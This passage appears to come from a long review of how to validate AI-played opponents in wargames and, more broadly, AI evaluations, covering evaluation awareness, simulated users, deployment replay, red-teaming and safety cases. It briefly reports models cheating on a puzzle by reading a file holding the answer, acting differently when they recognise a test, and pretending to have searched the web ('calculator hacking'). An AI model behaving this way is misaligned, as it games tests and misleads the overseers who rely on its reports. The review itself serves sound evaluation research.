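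Google DeepMind does not claim to have shown that these beliefs cause the behaviour. The mix of situations could explain part of the pattern. One of the three situations is openly a test of reasoning ability, in which Gemini has to guess a secret number and can cheat by opening the file that contains it. Gemini would correctly call this a puzzle, and it often cheats there. If the categories pool all three situations, believing that a situation is a puzzle will be associated with misconduct even if the belief has no effect. Telling the model at random that it is in a safety test, a puzzle or a role-play would better test whether the belief changes its behaviour.

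In a wargame, a model that plays a president and treats the crisis as a game without consequences may use nuclear weapons more readily than one that treats it as real. This could be another reason why many AI-played crises escalate. Researchers could check by classifying the players' reasoning in the same way.

Counting what models say about being tested also misses much of the information in their internal activity, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) compared the two in six models. Given one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, a simple linear measure of internal activity identified the test prompt more than 70 per cent of the time for every model, at the best stage of processing. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to an honesty test gave no sign of awareness. How test-like the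 internal activity was on a prompt also correlated only weakly with whether the model mentioned a test, at less than 0.19 in either direction.

The internal measure may partly have picked up differences in subject or style, because the test prompts and the ordinary ones came from different collections. But when Heidari and colleagues artificially shifted the internal activity of four of the models towards the test-like side, those models talked more about being tested. The measure therefore seems to capture something connected with awareness of being tested, even if it poorly predicts what a model will say about any one prompt.

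### Simulated customers against real people

The most direct check is to replace the simulated person with a real one and keep everything else the same. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, did this with τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent changes flights or handles returns for a customer. A language model normally plays the customer, and a program checks whether the agent has made the right changes to the company's records. Zhou and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in the benchmark's 165 tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators, using GPT-5.2 as the agent throughout.

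The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, and reached 77.8 per cent with one of them. The simulated customers made its job easier by giving more information at the start and complaining less about its mistakes. GPT-4o was unlike the human participants in several measurable ways:

| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
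|---|---|---|
| Short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Expressing uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| Switching to another approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

Zhou and colleagues scored each feature with

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller rate) / (sum of the two rates)

so GPT-4o scores about 48 for politeness. They combined such scores with two others, which measure whether the agent succeeds about equally often and whether the simulator rates the agent as people do. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0 out of 100. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. That human figure gives the simulators a realistic target, which the comparison of newer models with single groups of students lacked.

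Four models trained specifically to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions. A simulated customer that is both too helpful and too confused could therefore match the success rate for real people by accident, because the two errors could offset each other.

Zhou and colleagues also tried describing the differences in the prompt. In a trial on 50 tasks, GPT-5-mini became more human in some respects, but its overall score fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Adding the recommendations about Russia's missing threats and sensitivity to humiliation to a persona prompt could have similar side effects, so designers would need to measure all of the opponent's behaviour again after each change.

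In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested the shopping half of the same benchmark with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They first kept GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0 per cent with Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 75.9 per cent with Sonnet 4.5. A developer could therefore report an improvement of almost 9 points by changing only the simulated customer.

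To compare simulated customers with people, Seshadri and colleagues chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty. They set the levels by running each task five times with a simulated customer, so the agent's simulated success rates were 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 per cent, an average of 50. With American participants, the agent's success rate averaged 45.2 per cent, but the typical gap between simulated and human results at a given level was about 15 points. The simulation underestimated the agent's success on the hardest tasks (0 per cent simulated, 30.8 per cent with people) and overestimated it on tasks at the 60 per cent level (39.0 per cent with people).

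Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may come from how the researchers chose them. An agent that can complete a task 20 per cent of the time will fail all five runs about a third of the time, so some of the tasks at the zero level were probably there by chance. Chance less easily explains the gap at the 60 per cent level, though each level had only three tasks.

The simulation was also more accurate for some groups than others. Its typical error was about 12 points for white Americans who spoke Standard American English and 20 points for Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. The agent completed 50.6 per cent of the first group's tasks but only 39.4 per cent of the second group's. Among participants aged 18 to 34, the simulation's error was 13 points for the Standard American English speakers and between 16 and 19 points for Indians, Kenyans and Nigerians. Testing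 with a standard simulated customer would have missed most of these differences.

Even the people in these studies were playing a role. They followed written instructions and had no cancelled flight or missing refund of their own, so real customers are probably more impatient. The results also concern customer service, and a simulator's errors could have a different effect in a test of whether a model manipulates people or helps criminals. Anthropic faced this problem when it tested whether a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 could run an influence campaign. The model's score fell in a range that the company associates with harmful manipulation, but Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive, partly because the model had been trying to influence simulated people.

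### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI can test a new model without simulating users. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take real conversations between users and an older model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model checks these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as producing banned sexual content or deceiving the user about tools. The share of bad replies is a forecast of how often the new model will misbehave after release, which OpenAI can later check against real use.

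A test that replays real users' messages is hard for a model to distinguish from real use. When asked to classify transcripts, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1 per cent of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4 per cent of real conversations and at least 98.9 per cent of transcripts from traditional evaluations.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts of how often models produce faults. The researchers froze their forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the results, though they had updated the method after the model's release, and they made forecasts for earlier models retrospectively. The median error across all of these was a factor of 1.5, so if a fault really occurs 10 times in 100,000 messages, a typical forecast might be 15 or 6.7. Where the rate of a fault had changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the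 direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right in 7 of the same 13.

Simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as the previous model did better than those tests. This forecast was closer to the actual rate than the replay method in 9 of the 20 categories, and the replay method's average score was no better. Williams and colleagues point out that the replay method was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. But nobody knows before release which categories those will be, and a forecast of no change will always do badly on categories selected because they changed. The replay method is more useful for warning that something may be changing than for estimating every rate more accurately.

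The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for information. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 messages, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Williams and colleagues traced most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the live product. If the replay had reproduced the product perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

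Agents that use many tools are harder to replay, because the files and websites they used may have changed since. OpenAI has another model simulate the tools' responses. At first, a judge mistook the simulated version for the real one in 11.6 per cent of pairs. Giving the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, records of similar tool use and read-only access to online services raised this to 49.5 per cent, about the rate expected from guessing. The researchers improved the simulator and the judge in turn over eight rounds, so a judge not involved in those rounds would be a useful further check.

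Outsiders do not have OpenAI's private data, but they can replay WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's recent data. In a separate analysis, OpenAI found that 95 per cent of the WildChat forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is accurate enough to tell common faults from very rare ones, but not to detect that a fault has become twice as common.

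None of this covers hostile actors who have not yet appeared. If a certain kind of attack occurs once in n conversations and researchers replay m of them, the chance of including at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/n)^m

A sample of one million conversations has about a 10 per cent chance of containing an attack that occurs once in ten million. OpenAI says its method cannot be expected to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages. If nobody has tried an attack yet, perhaps because it depends on an ability that only the new model has, even a larger sample of old conversations will not contain it.

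The sample also leaves out business customers, temporary chats and people who do not let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so it probably misses careful attackers. The method also regenerates only one reply. A real attacker would read that reply and change tactics, but the recorded user cannot respond to it.

Wargame designers would face the same problem if they replayed an adversary's recorded moves from a past crisis. The first moves would be authentic, but once the players did something new, the record would contain no response to it. The designers would then need a person or a model to play the adversary.

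### Simulated attackers and human testers

Developers therefore still need someone to play the attacker. Anthropic argues for automated testing mainly because there are far more possible situations than people can examine by hand. It accepts that the abilities of today's models limit what an AI auditor can find, and recommends that researchers read the transcripts instead of relying on the scores alone. OpenAI describes its replay method as an addition to adversarial testing.

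Simulated attackers can generally try many more variations than human testers at low cost, and repeat them exactly on the next model. Human testers can bring specialist knowledge and notice weaknesses they weren't told to look for. The two groups may therefore find different problems, so counting successes will not show how well one can replace the other.

It is more informative to see how far their findings overlap. If simulated attackers find A distinct problems, human testers independently find B, and C problems are on both lists, a standard estimate of the total is

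total ≈ A × B / C

With 40 problems on one list, 30 on the other and 12 on both, the estimated total is 100. The two groups of testers have found 58 between them, which leaves about 42 undiscovered. If both groups tend to find the easiest problems, the overlap will be larger than chance would produce and the true total will be higher than the estimate.

Human testers also differ from real attackers. They usually work with permission for a few days or weeks, and they are paid whether or not they succeed. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may keep trying for a year, and will not report what it finds.

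## How much evidence should be required before anyone relies on an AI-played opponent?

An agency could test an AI-played opponent forever, so someone eventually has to decide that the evidence is good enough. In *Position*, Matlin (2026) sets one of the strictest conditions, arguing that no wargame that uses language models should inform planning, doctrine, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case. Other critics raise objections to AI players that more testing might never resolve. Defenders reply that human players have serious faults too.

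### What a safety case would contain

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) defines a safety case as an assessable argument that risks have been reduced to an appropriate level. Engineers have long written such cases for railways and nuclear plants. For an AI-played opponent, the main claim might be that a naval staff can plan patrols with it without being badly misled. The staff would break that claim into smaller ones, give evidence for each and list the assumptions. Outsiders could audit the case if they could rerun the tests and trace every claim to prompts, game logs and test results.

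The same paper discusses arguing that a misaligned AI system is safe either because it is unable to do the harm or because safeguards would prevent it. Only the second argument helps much here, because a model needs no special ability to give bad advice. The staff might argue, for example, that an error would do little damage because two analysts must reach the same conclusion without seeing the simulation.

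Matlin thinks ordinary benchmarks cannot show that language models are safe in open-ended wargames, where the models may decide both what an actor attempts and what happens as a result. Wargames can expose failures, but Matlin does not accept them as safety cases on their own. Matlin thinks their proper use today is to stress-test AI agents that would influence real decisions.

Matlin names five failure modes. An invented wargame in which a navy responds after a rival closes a strait can illustrate what each name suggests.

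- **Decision laundering.** An admiral who already wants to send a carrier orders games until one supports the idea, then cites that game as the reason. His superiors may not question it. ANU's *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025) warns of automation bias, a tendency to accept computer output without question, which can also make people less likely to use and maintain their own judgement.
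- **Adjudication opacity.** A model rules that mines sank two of the navy's six ships, and nobody can find out why it was not none or five. Every later move depends on that ruling.
- **Role collapse.** The rival's cautious foreign minister and its aggressive fleet commander start giving the same advice, much as teams of pacifists and sociopaths made similar choices in the 2024 Taiwan game.
- **Escalation-through-adjudication.** Both governments order restraint, but the model that decides the results adds a collision with forty deaths, and the next turn begins in a worse crisis. The rules of Payne's game could also do this, since accidents turned two limited nuclear choices into all-out war.
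- **Failure of strategic imagination.** The simulated rival lays mines every time and never thinks of putting pressure on the shipping insurers. League and Dawson met an extreme case in a set of Napoleonic wargames, where France always invaded Russia in 1812 whatever had happened in the game.

On this reading, two of the five failures come from the adjudicator and one from the people who use the results. A wargame could therefore be misleading even if the opponent is faithful, so a safety case has to cover the whole exercise.

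### Does a wargame need people?

Panda and Reddie argue that treating games between AI models as wargames is a category error. Wargames are meant to study how people think under strategic conditions, and a game without people produces no data on that. They see the error as confusing wargaming with an optimisation problem, where the aim is to find the best response among a defined set of actions. Human players bring professional habits, unspoken beliefs and attitudes to risk that might never come up in an interview. The organisers learn from how a team reached its decision as well as from the decision itself, which is why the discussion after a game matters so much.

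This argument is strong against games in which AI models play every side. It is weaker against a game in which people face an AI-played opponent, because the organisers can still observe how the human players make decisions. Panda and Reddie accept several supporting roles for AI, such as writing scenarios, preparing answers to players' requests for information and finding patterns in hundreds of pages of notes. They also accept red team assistants that help players think through the adversary's likely responses. They say none of these uses requires a model to simulate human strategic judgement. That is doubtful for the red team assistant, because a list of likely responses is a forecast and someone has to check it like any other.

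Cohen (2026), in *Don't Hold Your Breath on AI-Driven Wargaming*, doubts that language models will ever be able to conduct a matrix wargame, in which players propose moves and argue about whether they would work, as a professional does. In Cohen's view, even a model that mirrored human decisions would not capture how odd people are, alone and in groups. Human players may resent the facilitator or like another player, and models don't. People also forget things, and nobody has a good account of what they forget or how much, so a model's greater store of information makes it less like a human player.

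A model that reproduced both people's decisions and how they reach them would already include much of this oddness. The objection applies better to models that match only the average decision, as many do. Some of the oddness also comes from the players rather than the government they represent. A colonel's grudge against the facilitator reveals nothing about the leadership in Beijing, though a real general's grudge against the defence minister might matter a great deal.

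Researchers can at least test the effect of forgetting. They could give human teams a ten-page briefing, ask them three hours later what they remember, and remove the forgotten facts from the model's prompt. If the model's choices then moved closer to the teams' choices, removing forgotten facts would be a practical way to address part of Cohen's objection.

### Human players as the standard

A month before Cohen's essay, League and Dawson argued that the fair standard for AI players is human play, not perfection. Human players' backgrounds create biases that are hard to measure, their physical and mental state changes from day to day, and games push them to act when real governments might wait. Most of the self-described analytic wargames League and Dawson reviewed had too few controls and no adequate measure of statistical significance.

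They agree with Panda and Reddie that games played only by AI reveal much more about the models than about how people would fight a war. But they think machine decision-making is worth studying in a wargame, because teams of people and AI systems may make future strategic decisions. If a rival government consults a language model in a crisis, a realistic simulation of that government may need to include one.

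League and Dawson also point out that AI players are worse than people in one way, because averaging several human teams removes some of their individual quirks, but every run of one model has the same biases. They compare this to a butcher's thumb on a scale, which makes the reading wrong no matter how often the butcher weighs the steak.

A simple calculation shows how the two kinds of error compare. Suppose researchers want to know how often a government would take some action, and the true rate is near 50 per cent. With n independent games,

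typical error ≈ √(bias² + 0.25/n)

If human teams share a bias of 5 percentage points, 20 teams give a typical error of about 12 points. A model with a bias of 10 points gives a slightly smaller error, about 10 points, after 1,000 runs, and it takes about 33 human teams to improve on that. If the model's bias is 25 points, five human teams give a smaller error than the model does, however many times it is run.

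Nobody knows the biases in advance. Trying several models and prompts shows how much the bias varies, but it doesn't reveal a bias that all the models share. League and Dawson therefore want to calibrate AI players against something outside the model, such as mathematically optimal play, historical cases or human players. They admit that none of these fully solves the problem.

Their standard is reasonable for an organiser choosing between a human and an AI red team. It is too low for an official deciding whether to act on the result, because a simulation may be as good as twenty human teams and still be too inaccurate for that decision.

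### Evidence for each purpose

Much of this disagreement comes from people having different uses in mind. The necessary evidence depends on what happens if the opponent is wrong:

| Purpose | Necessary tests | A result that rules the opponent out |
|---|---|---|
| Training partner | Experts check facts, rules and difficulty; instructors test what trainees have learned | Trainees win with a trick that works only against the software |
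| Generator of possibilities | Specialists check whether the real actor could carry out each option; staff compare the list with one from a human team | Nearly every option is impossible or already on the human team's list |
| Forecast | Held-back cases, simple baselines, changes of wording | It does no better than a simple rule on cases it cannot have memorised |
| Basis for a real decision | All the tests for a forecast, plus a comparison with human experts, independent evidence and an outside audit | The case for acting collapses without the simulation, or the opponent failed on the kind of event at stake |

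The U.S. Army War College (2026) is developing a wargame in which language models create the scenarios, to give its students repeated practice in building campaigns. In such a course, an AI-played opponent that always backed down after a third warning would do harm by teaching students to issue three warnings. Cohen remarks that models may break a system's rules when they face an impossible task, which suggests also checking that the opponent is playing the game and not exploiting its software.

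A low success rate is acceptable when an AI-played opponent is used to generate possibilities. An exercise in which specialists reject 38 of 40 suggestions is still worthwhile if the other two expose real gaps in a plan. League and Dawson propose a useful test of whether a model is reciting history. The tester starts with the exact historical record, changes it step by step, and notes when the model stops producing the historical decision.

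Payne thinks simulation could become a powerful tool for studying how crises develop if researchers can establish where models do and do not imitate human strategic reasoning. To establish this, they would need to compare the models' whole sequences of moves, not only single choices, with those of human teams.

Relying on a simulated opponent for a real decision also requires evidence about the decision-maker. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests of whether the person who approves an AI system understands its safety case. An expert changes one fact and asks the decision-maker to predict the consequence, or plants an error in the case for the decision-maker to find. A minister who relies on a simulated opponent could take the same tests. If she cannot say which conclusions would fail if the historical comparison proved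 unreliable, she cannot judge how far to trust the simulation. The tests would also make decision laundering harder, because she could not justify her decision simply by pointing to the simulation's result.

### A protocol that combines several checks

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) gives a detailed example of how to combine different checks. In its simulation of the AI industry, language models play six AI companies, a regulator and several funders, which make decisions every month for 40 months, while customers follow fixed rules. The researchers asked whether benchmark scores track customers' satisfaction better when part of the benchmark stays secret. In the simulation, secrecy narrowed the gap between score and satisfaction on 10 of 13 benchmarks and widened it on the other three.

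The protocol first requires the simulation to get the direction of each effect and the order of the conditions right, but not the size of the effects. Dave and colleagues also labelled each structural assumption as calibrated to data, anchored in outside evidence or stipulated.

The researchers then replaced the language models with simple rule-following programs. The effect had the same direction in both versions for 12 of the 13 benchmarks, so the result probably does not depend on some habit of the language models. The conditions also ranked in the same order with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. This is weaker support, because Anthropic makes two of the three models and the researchers ran Opus and GPT-5.5 only three times per condition.

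In another check, which works like a placebo, the researchers kept the scoring the same and changed only how privately and how late the scores appeared. The gap on each benchmark widened in 40 to 70 per cent of runs, roughly what chance would produce. Under real secrecy, the gap on each of the three exceptional benchmarks widened in all ten runs with Sonnet. If the direction were random, this would happen to any one benchmark about once in a thousand times.

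Dave and colleagues also compared the simulation with a simple statistical model that used only the starting conditions. The simple model explained 97.4 per cent of the variation in the results, and the full simulation added 0.2 percentage points. They caution that most of this variation comes from fixed differences between benchmarks, so the comparison does not measure what the simulation adds. In a separate calculation, the companies' starting abilities predicted the wrong direction for three benchmarks, which suggests that the simulated months affected the results.

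The last part is an audit for simulations with several language models. It covers whether the agents have distinct backgrounds, how they interact, what they remember, whether the prompts steer them, whether they know the hypothesis and how realistic the setting is. It addresses the danger that agents running on the same model drift into agreement. The researchers kept words like "gaming" out of the prompts, and their code prevented any agent from seeing hidden information.

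Dave and colleagues disclose failed and missing checks. When they announced a cheap new rival model in the prompts, the simulated companies mentioned it in their reasoning, but their spending changed in different directions across runs, so the researchers drew no conclusion. They did not ask people in the industry whether the simulated companies seemed realistic. They call the simulation a source of hypotheses and do not claim that it predicts any real market.

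A wargame designer could copy nearly all of this and still not have validated the opponent. In the rule-based version, the scoring formulas produced between 93 and 96 per cent of the effect and changes in the companies' research contributed little, so the finding hardly depends on whether the simulated companies behave like real ones. In a wargame, the opponent's behaviour is usually the finding, so someone has to compare it with real decisions.

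### An illustration: a maritime crisis from claim to verdict

The following case and its numbers are invented. A naval staff builds a simulated government of Corvania, a coastal state that disputes an area of sea with its neighbour. The simulation is for a crisis game, but the staff also hopes to use it to forecast what Corvania will do.

The claim is that when a foreign vessel enters the disputed waters, the simulated government's first response will match the real government's more often than a simple rule would. The possible responses are to protest only, to shadow the vessel, to block or board it, and to fire. The claim does not cover later moves.

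For reference data, the staff collects every incident over twelve years that fits a fixed definition, including those the newspapers ignored, and finds 160. Two people who never see the simulation's output classify Corvania's responses. The staff uses the oldest 60 incidents to write the persona prompt and choose a model, and seals the other 100. Thirty of the sealed incidents happened after the model's training cut-off.

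The staff chooses two baselines before opening the sealed cases. One always predicts shadowing, the most common response in the first 60 incidents, and the other predicts that Corvania will repeat its last response. To pass, the simulation must beat the better baseline by at least 10 incidents, with less than a 5 per cent probability that luck explains the lead. It must correctly predict at least half of the forceful responses (boarding, blocking or firing). Its answer must stay the same in at least 80 incidents when only the wording changes. On the 30 recent incidents, it must at least match the better baseline.

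**The results.** Always predicting shadowing turns out to be the better baseline:

| Corvania's real response | Incidents | Simulation correct | Always predict shadowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protest only | 30 | 21 | 0 |
| Shadow the vessel | 52 | 40 | 52 |
| Block or board | 14 | 3 | 0 |
| Fire | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 64 | 52 |

The simulation is right and the rule wrong in 24 incidents, and the reverse happens in 12. If the two were equally good, a split at least this favourable to the simulation would occur about 3 per cent of the time, so the simulation passes the first test. It also passes on the 30 recent incidents, where it is right 18 times and the rule 16 times, but this margin is too small to exclude memory as the explanation for much of its lead in the first test.

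To check whether wording affects the answers, the staff turns the persona into a list, reverses the order of the options and translates the whole prompt into Corvania's language. The translation test follows *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), which fixed the first nine rounds of a crisis, had the model decide only the tenth and changed only the language. Because the history was fixed, the model's earlier choices could not explain any difference between languages. The simulated Corvania gives the same answer in 88 of the 100 incidents, enough to pass. Switching to another developer's model changes 27 answers, so the verdict applies only to the version the staff tested.

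The simulation predicted only 3 of Corvania's 18 forceful responses, a serious failure that is hidden by the total of 64 correct answers. It predicted force 5 times and was right 3 times. In the other 95 incidents it predicted a peaceful response, but Corvania used force in 15 of them, or 16 per cent. The staff would have put the risk of force at 18 per cent before consulting the simulation, so a prediction of peace should give them almost no reassurance.

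The staff can use the opponent to train officers for routine encounters once instructors have checked it for exploitable habits. The staff can also use the forecasts provisionally to prepare for a protest or shadowing, as long as they plan separately for force. Among the 82 incidents that stayed peaceful, the simulation was right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the simple rule.

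The staff's report should say that nobody may use the opponent to judge whether Corvania will board a ship or open fire, to predict a crisis beyond the first response, or to justify sending a vessel into the disputed waters. The approval should also end if Corvania's government or the model changes. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (2026) similarly requires re-certification for its own approvals, because newer versions may behave differently from the seven models it tested.

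The staff can run a new model on the same 100 incidents, as long as nobody adjusts the prompt in response to the results. If someone does, the staff will need new cases, and at about 13 incidents a year, collecting another 100 would take more than seven years.
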